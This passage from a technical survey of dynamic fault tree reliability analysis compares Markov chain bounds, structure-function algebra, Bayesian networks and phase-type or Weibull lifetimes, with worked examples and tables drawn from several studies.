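The difference comes from unlikely paths. Suppose the chain reaches a frontier state with probability 0.01, and one of the remaining events has a rate of 0.0001. The optimistic chain waits at least 10,000 time units on average for that event, so this state adds at least 100 to the upper bound, even if the true MTTF is 1. The lower bound leaves out any time the system might survive after the next failure and hardly changes when the program explores such a path. In bad cases, the program has to build almost the whole chain to lower the upper bound, and the extra bookkeeping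 then makes it slower than the ordinary method. An engineer who only has to show that the MTTF exceeds a limit needs just the lower bound and can avoid most of this work.

### Vehicle guidance at BMW

BMW's comparison of designs for automated driving, mentioned in the previous section, also tested these bounds. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of building a system that perceives the surroundings, plans a path and controls the brakes and other actuators. The system must keep working for a while after a fault because the driver may not be paying attention.

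They consider three designs. The first runs three copies of the whole function and uses a voter to reject an incorrect one. The second runs a full-featured nominal path alongside a simpler safety path, which takes over if the nominal path fails. The third has a main path and a fallback on cold standby. They then assign each design's functions to computing platforms and buses, and a program generates the complete tree within milliseconds. The failure rates are illustrative and do not describe a real car.

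The table lists six of their eight scenarios, with the unreliability over 10,000 hours of operation. The last two also have a second bus and more sensors and actuators.

| Design | Basic events | All elements | States | Unreliability | MTTF, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies with a voter | 76 | 233 | 5,377 | 0.016 | 86,000 |
| Nominal and safety path, one platform | 58 | 185 | 193 | 0.060 | 69,000 |
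| Nominal and safety path, three platforms | 70 | 211 | 5,953 | 0.010 | 340,000 |
| Main path and cold fallback | 57 | 170 | 385 | 0.010 | 310,000 |
| Nominal and safety path, five platforms | 96 | 266 | 109,369 | 0.017 | 280,000 |
| Nominal and safety path, eight platforms | 114 | 305 | 5,179,105 | 0.017 | 270,000 |

Putting both paths on one platform defeats the purpose of having two paths, and the resulting design is six times as unreliable as the version with three platforms. The three copies with a voter are about as unreliable as the eight-platform design over 10,000 hours, but their MTTF is less than a third as long.

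Ghadhab and colleagues compute nine measures: the unreliability, the MTTF, the average failure probability per hour, and six measures of degraded operation, in which the car drives safely but with reduced functions. The designs in the third and fourth rows have nearly the same unreliability, but the probability of losing full functionality within 10,000 hours is 0.052 for the first and 0.016 for the second. If the car may drive for only one more hour after degrading, nearly all system failures during the 10,000 hours occur without a degraded phase beforehand. A static tree cannot provide most of these measures, because they depend on what happened before the system failed.

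The eight-platform scenario is the best test of the bounds because its full chain took 34 minutes to build, and computing the unreliability took another 83 seconds. With a permitted relative error of 1%, Storm needed only 206,410 of the 5,179,105 states, about 4%, and finished within 12 seconds. The study states this error for the reliability, which is about 0.983. If that is meant literally, the absolute error could be almost 0.01, more than half the unreliability of 0.017.

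The approximation became more effective as Ghadhab and colleagues added latent faults, which remain in the system without causing it to fail. These faults multiply the number of states, but many of the added states are very unlikely. The number of states grows 47-fold from five platforms to eight, while the unreliability stays at 0.017.

Ghadhab and colleagues want guaranteed bounds because the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires metrics "precise enough to differentiate between different architectures". Bounds are enough to rank two designs if their intervals don't overlap. Even wide intervals would separate the single platform from the three platforms, but the cold fallback and the three platforms are so close that separating them would take much narrower intervals.

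### When the bounds stay loose

The gap between the two unreliability bounds equals the probability that the chain has reached a frontier state by the end of the mission. It is small if the explored part covers nearly all likely behaviour.

Suppose a highly redundant system has 100 different parts, each of which fails during the mission with probability 0.001. Exploring every combination of up to two failures takes 5,051 states if order doesn't matter, and leaves a gap of 0.00015. If each part fails with probability 0.05 instead, the program has to explore up to 14 failures for a similar gap, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ states. Less redundancy would reduce the number of states because many paths would end early in system failure. Unequal failure rates would also reduce it, since a few parts would then account for most failures and the program could concentrate on them.

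High redundancy causes another difficulty because the lower bound stays at zero until the program finds the first combination of failures that brings the system down, and the true unreliability may be far smaller than the gap between the bounds. An interval from 0 to 0.00015 shows that the unreliability is below 0.001, but not whether it is below one in a billion.

In *A Failure-Distance Based Method to Bound the Reliability …*, Suñé and Carrasco (2000) tighten the upper bound with the failure distance, the smallest number of further failures that can bring the system down. They make each frontier state pass through a short line of states, one for each failure still needed, rather than counting it as failed immediately. To ensure that the result is still an upper bound, they assume that every failure moves the chain closer to system failure, at a rate at least as high as the real one. For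 the AND gate over three events and a mission of length 0.1, a frontier state after one failure is still two failures away. Using the starting rate of 3 for both steps reduces the upper bound from 0.2592 to 0.0036.

Computing exact distances can take a lot of computation, so Suñé and Carrasco estimate lower bounds for them using a tree of AND and OR gates. They tested the method on a fault-tolerant computer with 114 components. The table gives the gap between the bounds as a percentage of the lower bound.

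| Mission | Explored failures | States | Gap, simple bounds | Gap, failure distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | up to 3 | 2,922 | 54% | 0.09% |
| 1 year | up to 3 | 2,922 | 297% | 12% |
| 5 years | up to 3 | 2,922 | 1,994% | 264% |
| 1 year | up to 5 | 114,243 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 years | up to 5 | 114,243 | 61% | 11% |

Longer missions widen the gap because more parts have time to fail. Using the failure distance helps in every row, and it added only 20 to 40% to the computing time on the two test systems. But it cannot replace exploring more states on the five-year mission, where even 114,243 states leave a gap of 11%.

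Khan and colleagues hit the same limit with Storm. For one model of a German railway station without repair, the program explored 15.6 million states in 18 hours and still could not match the precision of a simulation. On a sensor network with 5.19 million states, also without repair, requiring a gap below 0.001 made the partial method slower than building the whole chain, which took ten minutes. With repair, the partial method needed fewer states and remained faster than the full analysis. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to fail-safe gates, because without repair the program can spend its time exploring states from which the system can no longer fail.

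## Solving dynamic gates without a Markov chain

An engineer can find the unreliability of PAND(A, B) with one integral and no states. Several researchers have extended this to whole trees by writing the time of the top event as a formula in the failure times of the basic events, then computing the top event's probability from that formula. Other methods divide the mission into short intervals and replace the integrals with tables. Neither approach lists the states of the system, but the formulas can get very long and the tables very large.

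### An algebra of failure times

Merle, Roussel and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Algebraic Analysis of Fault Trees With Priority Dynamic Gates*, treat every event as the time at which it happens, and an event that never happens has the time infinity. If d(A) is the time of A, an AND gate over A and B fails at the later of d(A) and d(B), and an OR gate fails at the earlier one. To express order, they add a "before" operator. The event A ◁ B happens at time d(A) if d(A) < d(B), and otherwise never. With a dot for AND, the PAND gate becomes

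PAND(A, B) = B · (A ◁ B).

A second new operator covers events that happen at the same instant. Two independent components with continuous failure distributions have zero probability of failing simultaneously, but an FDEP gate can cause simultaneous failures. Elderhalli and colleagues therefore define PAND with an inclusive "before", so that simultaneous failures also satisfy the gate.

The formula for the top event is the structure function of the tree. Merle and colleagues prove theorems for rewriting it as a sum of products, where the plus sign stands for OR. Each product is a cut sequence, a set of failures that brings the system down if their order meets certain conditions.

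The 2010 algebra covered static gates, PAND and FDEP. Merle, Roussel and Lesage (2011), in *Dynamic fault tree analysis based on the structure function*, extended it to all dynamic fault trees. SPARE gates are harder because a spare's failure rate changes when it takes over. A common solution is to treat the spare's failure while waiting and its failure in use as two different events, here Cw and Cu. The three-leaf standby tree, OR(PAND(A, B), SPARE(B, C)), then has the structure function

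B · (A ◁ B) + B · (Cw ◁ B) + Cu · (B ◁ Cu).

The three products represent the three ways the system can fail: the switch fails before the primary does, the standby fails while waiting and then the primary fails, or the primary fails and then the standby fails in use.

### One integral per gate

To get a probability, an analyst needs the distribution of each gate's failure time. Amari, Dill and Howald gave an integral for each dynamic gate in 2003. *Safety Analysis Method of Mixed Failure Model using Temporal Bayesian Network* (Wei and Fang, 2022) derives the densities in the table. F is the probability that an input has failed by time t, f is the corresponding density, and d is the dormancy factor. The inputs must be independent, except that a spare's failure rate depends on when it takes over.

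| Gate | Density of the gate's failure time at t |
|---|---|
| AND(A, B) | F_A(t) f_B(t) + F_B(t) f_A(t) |
| OR(A, B) | f_A(t) (1 − F_B(t)) + f_B(t) (1 − F_A(t)) |
| PAND(A, B) | F_A(t) f_B(t) |
| SPARE(A, B), cold | ∫₀ᵗ f_A(x) f_B(t − x) dx |
| SPARE(A, B), warm | f_B(t) ∫₀ᵗ f_A(x) (1 − F_B(x))^(d−1) dx + f_A(t) (1 − (1 − F_B(t))^d) |

In the PAND row, B fails at time t, after A has failed. In the last row, the first term covers a spare that takes over at time x and fails at t. The second covers a spare that fails while waiting, before the primary fails at t. Integrating a density up to the end of the mission gives the unreliability. For a primary and a warm spare with failure rate 1 and d = 0.5, the unreliability at time 1 is 0.3426, the same as from the Markov chain.

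If no event feeds two gates, an analyst can work up the tree one gate at a time, passing up a distribution instead of a single probability. This avoids the error caused by substituting a constant rate for a subtree below a dynamic gate. In the earlier example, the first input of a PAND gate is an AND of two events, and every event has rate 1. Integrating (1 − e^(−t))² e^(−t) from 0 to 1 gives the exact value, (1 − e^(−1))³/3, or 0.0842. The formulas also work for any failure distribution.

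### The cascaded PAND system by hand

The cascaded PAND system, PAND(A, PAND(C, D)), shows how short such a calculation can be. A, C and D are AND gates over four basic events with rate 1, so each has failed by time t with probability

F(t) = (1 − e^(−t))⁴.

The inner gate is D · (C ◁ D), and if it fails, it does so at the moment D fails. The structure function of the whole tree is therefore D · (C ◁ D) · (A ◁ D), which means that A and C must both fail before D. The unreliability is

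∫₀ᵗ F(s)² f(s) ds = F(t)³/3 = (1 − e^(−t))¹²/3.

At time 1 this is 0.001357, in agreement with Galileo's result from the Markov chain.

The factor of one third can also be found without an integral. A, C and D are identical, so once all three have failed, their six possible orders are equally likely, and D comes last in two of them. If the three gates had different failure rates, the orders would no longer be equally likely, but the unreliability would still be the single integral of F_A(s) F_C(s) f_D(s).

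### When the formula explodes

No event occurs twice in the cascaded PAND system, but B occurs in all three products of the standby tree, so their probabilities can't simply be added. An analyst has to use inclusion-exclusion, adding the probabilities of the individual cut sequences, subtracting those of all pairs happening together, adding those of all triples, and so on.

With the rates used earlier (1 for the switch, 2 for each unit in use and 1 for the waiting standby), the cut sequences have probabilities of 0.23119, 0.23119 and 0.46238 for a mission of length 1. The second and third exclude each other, because the standby cannot fail both before and after the primary. The first can happen together with either of the others, with a total probability of 0.17711. The unreliability is

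0.23119 + 0.23119 + 0.46238 − 0.17711 = 0.74765,

which agrees with the eight-state chain.

Inclusion-exclusion over m cut sequences produces up to 2^m − 1 terms, which is more than a million for 20 sequences. Many of these terms are nested integrals. Zhou, Xiang and Wong (2020) say that algebraic methods take so long because of inclusion-exclusion, and Kabir and colleagues, in their work on modularization, warn that finding a closed formula can be "prohibitively expensive".

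For short missions, an analyst can often leave out the corrections. Adding the three probabilities in the standby tree gives a result 24% too high for a mission of length 1, but only 0.3% too high for one of length 0.01. The sum is never too low, so it is a safe estimate.

Another way is to rewrite the formula as mutually exclusive terms, whose probabilities can be added. Schilling (2015), in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis*, does this with a similar temporal logic, developed at BMW because static trees gave overly cautious results for car electronics. Schilling also describes two approximations that greatly reduce the computation. For the cascaded PAND system, all twelve basic events must occur, and the last must be one of the four under D, so four terms are enough, one for each of those events. Each term has probability (1 − e^(−t))¹²/12.

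Shared spares make the formulas grow in a different way. If two SPARE gates share a spare, one gate also fails when its primary fails after the other gate's primary, because the spare is already taken. Each gate's formula has to include events from the other gate. The pump unit of the cardiac assist system, with two pumps and one shared cold spare, can fail in four sequences, because either pump may fail first and the two remaining units may then fail in either order. Each sequence has probability 0.0513 at time 1, and the four add up to the known 0.2052. If ten pumps share one spare and the system fails only when all eleven units are broken, there are 10 · 10! sequences, or about 36 million, while a Markov chain that only counts the failures of identical pumps has 12 states.

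Formulas this long are easy to get wrong. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) defines the failure times as random variables inside a theorem prover, so a computer can check both the probability formulas and the simplification of the tree.

### Decision diagrams over failure sequences

A BDD keeps static trees small by storing shared parts of a Boolean function only once. *Sequence Algebra, Sequence Decision Diagrams and Dynamic Fault Trees* (Rauzy, 2011) applies a similar idea to ordered failures. Its algebra builds on that of Merle and colleagues and describes sequences of failures of non-repairable components. A sequence decision diagram, adapted from a type of BDD for sets of combinations, represents a set of these sequences as one graph. Sequences that continue in the same way can share the rest of their path.

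The benefit can be estimated for the cascaded PAND system. The last failure must be one of D's four events and the other eleven can come in any order, so there are 4 · 11!, or 159,667,200, sequences. A diagram that follows the sequences from the first failure and merges identical endings still needs a separate point for each set of events yet to fail that includes at least one of D's events. There are 3,840 such sets, which is far fewer than the number of sequences but about the same as the number of states in the Markov chain after pruning, 3,842.

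Rauzy is cautious about both the algebra and the diagrams in a later paper, *Towards a Sound Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2015). Neither had been tried on large models of real systems, and expressing order seemed to require a lot of computation. The diagrams also assume that every component is active from the start. Rauzy suggests treating each standby component as a task that begins when the component is activated and ends when it fails. Two such tasks can be arranged in thirteen ways, such as one overlapping the other or one starting when the other ends, and the algebra would need an operator for each.

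Repair is a more basic obstacle. These methods keep only minimal sequences, since a longer sequence adds nothing if part of it is already enough to cause the failure. But suppose a component fails every 1,000 hours on average, is repaired almost instantly, and has to work for 10,000 hours. Exactly three failures are then about 17 times as likely as exactly one. Discarding the longer sequence would lose most of the probability, so Rauzy concludes that such diagrams cannot be used for repairable components.

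Other researchers have developed sequential, multiple-valued and conditional versions of BDDs. Zhou and colleagues developed the conditional version for trees with SPARE gates. In 2022, Basgöze and colleagues knew of no available tool for any of these methods and considered it unclear how well the methods would handle large trees.

### Dividing the mission into intervals

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities, each with a table of its probabilities given the values of the quantities that feed into it. Boudali and Dugan (2005) use one for dynamic fault trees in *A discrete-time Bayesian network reliability modeling and analysis framework*. They divide the mission into n equal intervals. Every basic event and gate becomes a node with n + 1 possible values, one for failure in each interval and one for surviving the mission.

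For a basic event, the table gives the probability of failing in each interval. The table for an AND, OR or PAND gate contains only zeros and ones, because the intervals in which its inputs fail determine when the gate fails. An AND gate fails in the later interval and an OR gate in the earlier one. A PAND gate over A and B fails in the same interval as B if A fails earlier, and survives if A fails later. If both fail in the same interval, the network does not record which failed first.

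PAND(A, B), with rates 1 and 2, a mission of length 1 and two intervals, shows how much ties matter.

| Event | Fails in first half | Fails in second half | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3935 | 0.2387 | 0.3679 |
| B | 0.6321 | 0.2325 | 0.1353 |

The gate certainly fails if A fails in the first half and B in the second, which has probability 0.3935 × 0.2325 = 0.0915. Both fail in the same half with probability

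0.3935 × 0.6321 + 0.2387 × 0.2325 = 0.3042.

The network therefore gives 0.0915 if ties do not count as failures of the gate and 0.3957 if they do. The exact value is 0.2312.

### How fast the error shrinks

With n intervals and a mission of length t, the probability that A fails in a given short interval is about f_A(s) t/n, where s is a time in that interval, and similarly for B. Multiplying the two and adding up over all intervals gives the probability of a tie:

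(t/n) ∫₀ᵗ f_A(s) f_B(s) ds.

For the example, this is about 0.633/n. Within a very short interval, the two orders are almost equally likely, so about half of the ties are real failures of the gate. Ignoring all ties makes the result too low by about 0.317/n, and counting them all makes it too high by about the same amount. Getting within 1% of the exact value takes about 137 intervals.

| Intervals | Ties do not count | Ties count | Half the ties count |
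|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0915 | 0.3957 | 0.2436 |
| 5 | 0.1704 | 0.2962 | 0.2333 |
| 10 | 0.2001 | 0.2633 | 0.2317 |
| 20 | 0.2155 | 0.2472 | 0.2313 |
| 100 | 0.2280 | 0.2344 | 0.2312 |

Counting half the ties, by entering one half in the gate's table for each tie, is much more accurate. The error then falls as 1/n², and five intervals are enough for 1% accuracy. However, this can give wrong results in larger trees. If A and B fail at different instants, PAND(A, B) and PAND(B, A) cannot both fail, but if each gate splits its ties independently, the network assigns a nonzero probability to both failing. If an FDEP gate makes A and B fail at the same instant, the tie is real and should not be split.

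Static gates cause no such error. The earlier or later of two intervals is always known, so the network gives a static tree's exact unreliability at the end of the mission even with one interval. In the cascaded PAND system, the AND gates are exact and all of the error comes from comparing A, C and D. With ten intervals, the result is 0.00098 if ties don't count and 0.00177 if they do, while the exact value is 0.00136. The relative error is larger than for PAND(A, B) because A, C and D are likely to fail only late in the mission, which makes ties more common.

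### How fast the tables grow

With n intervals, a gate with k inputs has (n + 1)^k combinations of input values, and its table has n + 1 entries for each combination. With 20 intervals, the table has 9,261 entries for two inputs and about 4 million for four. With 100 intervals, it has about 1 million for two inputs and 10 billion for four.

Splitting a large gate into a chain of two-input gates avoids most of this. With 20 intervals, a four-input AND gate becomes three smaller gates whose tables have 27,783 entries in total. Wei and Fang describe earlier work by Khakzad that breaks tables up in a similar way, and work by Fang that stores them as decision trees. More recently, *Discrete-Time Bayesian Networks Applied to Flexible Coping Strategies* (2023) studied backup measures for nuclear plants using an algorithm that simplifies the tables.

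The calculation can be slow even when the tables are small. If no event feeds more than one gate, a program can work up the tree and keep only n + 1 probabilities per gate. But if gates share events, it has to keep joint probabilities for the nodes that depend on each other, and each additional node multiplies the number of these probabilities by n + 1.

Kabir, Walker and Papadopoulos, in *Reliability Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, measured this growth on a ship's fuel system, in which a standby pump can replace either of two main pumps but not both. They modelled the failure of one engine's fuel supply as a temporal fault tree, which is similar to a dynamic fault tree but has its own gates for the order of events, and solved it for a 10,000-hour mission.

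| Intervals | Failure probability | Time, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1114 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 0.1187 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 0.1242 | 1,011 |
| 15 | 0.1260 | 12,879 |
| 20 | 0.1268 | 84,889 |

The calculation took 84 times as long with 20 intervals as with 10, but the error due to the intervals should only have halved, as it did for PAND(A, B). Kabir, Walker and Papadopoulos consider 12 intervals an acceptable compromise, which gave 0.1250 in about three seconds.

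The analytical formula used for comparison gives 0.1353, but the network's results do not seem to be converging to that value. If the error is proportional to 1/n, the last few rows point to a limit of about 0.129. More intervals would then not close the remaining gap of 0.006, which must have another cause, such as an approximation in the formula or a difference in how the two methods treat the tree.

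Wei and Fang compared the discrete-time network with an exact Markov chain result for the X2000 avionics system over 100 hours. With 20 intervals, the network's error averaged 0.0032 and reached 0.0154. The tree's only dynamic gate is a warm SPARE gate with two buses. Static gates are exact at the end of each interval, so any error at those points must come from the SPARE gate.

### Uneven intervals and continuous time

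Equal intervals waste computation on parts of the mission where little happens. In *Improved Dynamic Fault Tree modelling using Bayesian Networks*, Marquez, Neil and Fenton let the program choose the intervals. It starts with a coarse division, estimates where the approximation is worst, and refines the division there. Users also don't have to fill in any tables. In an example with two redundant processing units, the program gave 0.014 for a 5,000-hour mission after 40 rounds. The paper calls this figure the reliability, but it must be the unreliability. Multiplying the probabilities by hand gives about 0.0123, so even this purely static example had an error of about 14%.

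*A continuous-time Bayesian network reliability modeling, and analysis framework* (Boudali and Dugan, 2006) removes the intervals. Each node represents an exact failure time, and a formula replaces each gate's table. This avoids artificial ties and, for some trees, gives a closed-form result. The calculation involves the same kinds of integrals as the temporal algebra, and they can become just as unwieldy.

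Wei and Fang's own method is a compromise that divides the mission into a few pieces and approximates each failure density by a polynomial on each piece. Products and integrals of polynomials are also polynomials, so once a program has fitted the densities, it can compute the integrals exactly. With three pieces and polynomials of degree five, the average error for the X2000 system fell from 0.0032 to 0.0002 and the largest from 0.0154 to 0.0021. The calculation took 12.6 milliseconds instead of 79.8, not counting the time to fit the polynomials or set up the intervals. Wei and Fang have not yet extended the method to spares shared by several gates.

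A dynamic Bayesian network, which the program RADYBAN generates from a fault tree, records whether each component is working at each time step, rather than when it fails. Its tables describe how each step depends on the one before, so they stay the same size however many steps the mission has. A PAND gate needs a node that records which input failed first, and two failures in the same step still count as simultaneous. If many components depend on each other, an exact calculation may have to carry the probability of every combination of their states from one step to the next, which brings back the state-space explosion.

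Engineers can also use all these networks to infer the causes of a failure. In the standby tree, the PAND gate has failed by time 1 with probability 0.2312 and the system with probability 0.7476. If an engineer finds at time 1 that the system has failed, the probability that the switch broke before the primary is 0.2312/0.7476, or 31%. A Bayesian network can update every node's probability in this way when an engineer enters what is known about a failure. *Reliability analysis of phased-mission system with common cause failure* (2025) applies the discrete-time version to missions with several phases in which one cause can disable several components.

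## Failure times that are not exponential

The formulas and interval tables of the previous section work with any failure distribution. Markov chains require exponential ones. The difference lies in the failure rate, which TU Delft's *Failure distributions* defines as

r(t) = f(t)/(1 − F(t)),

the density of failure at age t among parts that have survived until t. It is constant only for the exponential distribution. A constant rate rules out wear, which makes the rate rise with age. It also rules out early defects and gradual debugging, which make it fall, and fixed delays, after which something happens at a known time.

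Engineers often use a Weibull distribution, F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/η)^β), for parts whose failure rate changes with age. The rate rises if the shape β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the cooling system that Andrews and Tolo analyse, a fan motor has shape 1.5 and scale η = 12,000 hours, and it must run for 30 days (720 hours) in an emergency. A new motor fails within that time with probability 0.015, and one that has already run for 12,000 hours with probability 0.087. A constant rate with the same mean life gives 0.064 for both. Andrews and Tolo also doubt that repair rates are ever constant, since repair is not a random process.

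A Markov chain cannot distinguish the two motors because its states record which parts have failed but not the ages of the others. Adding each part's age to the state would fix this, but age is continuous, so the chain would have infinitely many states.

### Replacing an event by a chain of phases

A program can record age roughly by dividing a part's life into phases. The simplest version is the Erlang distribution, in which a part passes through k phases, each with the same rate r:

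Phase 1 —r→ Phase 2 —r→ … —r→ Phase k —r→ Failed

The time in each phase is exponential, so the whole system is still a CTMC. The part has failed by time t with probability

F(t) = 1 − e^(−rt) Σ (rt)^i / i!,

where i runs from 0 to k − 1. Its mean life is k/r, and its relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1/√k.

An acyclic phase-type distribution allows more general chains. Each phase may have its own rate, and a part may start in any of several phases, skip phases or fail directly from any phase, but it cannot return to an earlier one. Two parallel starting phases, one with a high rate and one with a low rate, describe a batch with some defective parts. The batch's failure rate falls as the defective parts fail. If the row vector a holds the starting probabilities and the matrix T holds the rates between phases, with the negative of each phase's total outflow rate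 on its diagonal, then F(t) = 1 − a e^(Tt) **1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Guck, Katoen and colleagues allow such distributions for basic events in *Smart Railroad Maintenance Engineering with Stochastic Model Checking* and note that they can match any distribution to a given precision.

Dividing a component's life into phases does not change the gates, because they react only to the last step, from a phase to failure. In PAND(A, B), suppose A has two phases with rate 2 each, which keeps its mean life at 1, and B keeps its constant rate of 2. If the program stops tracking A once B has failed, the chain has five states instead of four. The unreliability at time 1 falls from 0.2312 to 0.1467 because A fails before B less often. Assuming a constant rate for A would therefore give a result 58% too high.

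For warm spares, one must also decide how to apply the dormancy factor. With a factor of 0.5, the program can halve the rate of every phase, so that a waiting part ages at half speed, or it can halve the failure rate that the part would have at each age. The two methods are equivalent when the failure rate is constant. For a part with two phases of equal rate, halving the phase rates makes an early failure about a quarter as likely as in use, while halving the failure rate makes it about half as likely. With either method, a spare that has aged while waiting must keep its phase when it takes over.

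### How well a few phases fit

In *Are Markov Models Effective for Storage Reliability Modelling?*, Karmakar and Gopinath (2015) test phases on disk arrays. They model each disk separately and combine the models into one chain, much as a program does for the leaves of a fault tree. Disk life follows a Weibull distribution with shape 1.12 and scale 461,386 hours. In their simpler model, a disk fails at a rate of 1.72 per million hours in its first phase and 2.88 in its second, and moves from the first to the second at a rate of 2.49. These three rates reproduce the first three moments of the Weibull distribution.

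They then counted double disk failures in arrays of six disks, and compared the results with a simulation that used the Weibull distributions directly.

| Phases per disk life | States | Error after 1 year | Error after 10 years | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,280 | 26.5% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 33,985 | −0.7% | 0.4% | 4.3 minutes |

The simulation took 8 minutes. For arrays of eight disks that survive two failures, data loss is much rarer, and the simulation took 26 hours, compared with 12.6 minutes for the two-phase model. The model's errors for these arrays ranged from −9% to 20% over ten years, although the simulation was accurate only to about 4%.

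The large error in the first year comes mostly from the fit of the disk life. The two-phase distribution never differs from the Weibull distribution by more than 0.006, but only 1.17% of disks fail in the first year. The two phases give 1.51%, which is 28% too many, and a constant rate with the correct mean would give 1.96%, or 67% too many. A fit that looks good over a part's whole life can therefore be poor for a short mission, and most fault trees deal with short missions. Karmakar and Gopinath chose the rates of the three-phase model differently, by matching the failure rate over the first ten years, so its better result may be due as much to the choice of period as to the extra phase.

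Repair times were harder to fit. Rebuilding a disk takes at least 6 hours and 16.6 on average, with a relative spread of 33%. Matching the moments with two phases gave complex numbers for some of the rates, because two phases cannot have a relative spread below 71%. Karmakar and Gopinath instead used an Erlang distribution with three phases, although nine would have been needed to match the spread. Their distribution has the correct mean, but under it about one rebuild in ten finishes within the first 6 hours, when none should.

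They also warn that the fit gets worse for parts that wear out quickly. With a Weibull shape of 2, the failure rate keeps rising linearly, while the rate of any phase-type distribution eventually levels off.

### The cost in states

An event with k phases has k + 1 possible conditions, including failure, so n such events have (k + 1)^n combinations, before accounting for the order of failures. The table gives this number for twelve events with Erlang lifetimes.

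| Phases per event | Relative spread | Combinations for 12 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4,096 |
| 2 | 71% | 531,441 |
| 5 | 45% | 2,176,782,336 |
| 25 | 20% | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

Nearly fixed delays are the hardest to approximate with phases. A timer or scheduled inspection whose standard deviation is 10% of its mean needs 100 phases. No other arrangement uses fewer, because the Erlang distribution has the smallest relative spread of all phase-type distributions with the same number of phases. An exact delay would need infinitely many. The phases also slow down uniformization, since a delay with mean m and k phases needs a rate of k/m for each phase. A one-hour timer with 100 phases adds 100 per hour to the uniformization rate, however slowly everything else in the system fails.

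In published results, the chain does grow, but less than (k + 1)^n suggests. For a version of the cardiac assist system with phase-type lifetimes, Katoen and Stoelinga report that CORAL's largest chain grew from 36 states to 40,052, and its running time from 94 to 231 seconds.

An analyst can keep the Markov chain small in several ways. Only the parts that age need phases, and if just one of twelve events has five phases, there are 12,288 combinations. If parts are identical, the program only has to count how many are in each phase. In the cascaded PAND system with five phases per event, this leaves 126 distinguishable combinations for each group of four and about two million for the three groups together, instead of 2.2 billion. If the twelve events instead formed three separate modules of four under a static gate, and the order of failures within each module didn't matter, the three chains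 would need at most 3,888 combinations in total, even if no two events were alike.

### Semi-Markov models

A semi-Markov process avoids phases by letting the time spent in a state have any distribution. As in a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. The model consists of functions Q_ij(t), each the probability that a process that has just entered state i makes its next jump to state j within time t. If G_i(t) is the sum of these over all j, the probability P_ij(t) of being in j a time t after entering i satisfies

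P_ij(t) = δ_ij (1 − G_i(t)) + Σ_k ∫₀ᵗ P_kj(t − x) dQ_ik(x),

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term covers the case of no jump so far. The second covers a first jump to k at time x, after which the process starts afresh in k with t − x left.

Restarting the clock at each state change is correct for a cold standby, because the spare begins its life when the primary fails. Three states are therefore enough, whatever the two lifetime distributions are: primary in use, spare in use, and failed. If each unit has a two-phase Erlang lifetime with mean 1, the pair fails by time 1 with probability 0.1429. With exponential lifetimes of the same mean, the probability is 0.2642.

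A semi-Markov model is wrong when two ageing parts run at once. If A fails first in PAND(A, B), B is already partly worn, but the model's state "A has failed" does not record B's age. If A and B have two phases each and keep their mean lives of 1 and 1/2, the exact unreliability at time 1 is 0.1938. A semi-Markov model that treats B as new after A's failure gives 0.1618, about a sixth too low. The error disappears if B has a constant failure rate, because B's remaining life then does not depend on its age.

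Karmakar and Gopinath describe the same flaw in ordinary Markov models of disk arrays, where replacing one disk makes all the others as good as new. Giving each disk its own phases removes much of this error, because repairing a disk then resets only that disk's phase.

A phase approximation can also start from a semi-Markov model. *Towards the Automated Verification of Weibull Distributions* specifies Weibull failures of satellite subsystems as semi-Markov models, then approximates these models by Markov chains for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker like Storm. Wong, Lu and colleagues (2026) automate this conversion in *Bridging Weibull Failure Models and CTMC Verification*. They report accurate reliability estimates on representative subsystems, with much less growth in the number of states.

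### A different method for each module

Most parts of a tree may not need any of this, so several researchers choose a method for each module. Kabir and colleagues describe an earlier semi-Markov method that works up the tree one gate at a time, like the integrals of the previous section. Its running time grows only with the number of gates, but it too gives wrong results if an event feeds several gates. On a tree with such an event, Kabir and colleagues found that its results were further from Galileo's than those of their own method.

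Andrews and Tolo's method uses formulas for static modules. It translates dynamic modules and those with shared events into Petri nets, which it solves as Markov chains if all the rates are constant and by simulation otherwise. In their cooling system, only the fan motor and the two heat exchangers, which also wear out, need a simulated Petri net. Simulation can draw failure times from any distribution. Budde and colleagues (2022) describe it as the alternative to numerical methods, which usually accept only exponential distributions and combinations of them, such as Erlang and acyclic phase-type distributions.

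Chiacchio, D'Urso and colleagues (2012), in *A Weibull-based compositional approach for hierarchical dynamic fault trees*, combine solved modules using Weibull distributions. The Weibull distribution's second parameter makes a large difference below a dynamic gate. In the earlier example of a PAND gate over a module and a basic event, replacing the module with an exponential event gave a result 38% too high. A Weibull distribution that matches the module's failure probability at times 0.5 and 1 gives 0.0850, 1% above the exact 0.0842.

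Kabir and colleagues also tested their method on a tree with Weibull lifetimes. Its top event is a PAND gate whose first input is an AND of five events and whose second is an OR of another five. Three events under the OR gate have Weibull lifetimes with shape 0.1 and scale 20 hours, and the other events have constant rates. Over 300 hours, the simulated Petri net gave the same curve as the algebra of Merle and colleagues.

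Integrating over the failure times gives an unreliability of 0.0084 at 300 hours. Replacing the three Weibull lifetimes with constant rates that have the same means would give 0.196, which is 23 times too high. Constant rates that match each event's probability of failing within 300 hours would still give 0.113, more than 13 times too high. The Weibull events tend to fail almost immediately, before the five events under the AND gate, and the PAND gate can then never fail. Constant rates spread these failures over the mission or push them far beyond it, so the AND gate fails first much more often.

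These lifetimes are extreme. Half of the parts fail within 31 minutes, but the mean life is more than 8,000 years. The disks, with a shape parameter of 1.12, are closer to ordinary hardware, but a constant rate still overstates their first-year failures by two thirds.

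## Estimating the failure probability by simulation

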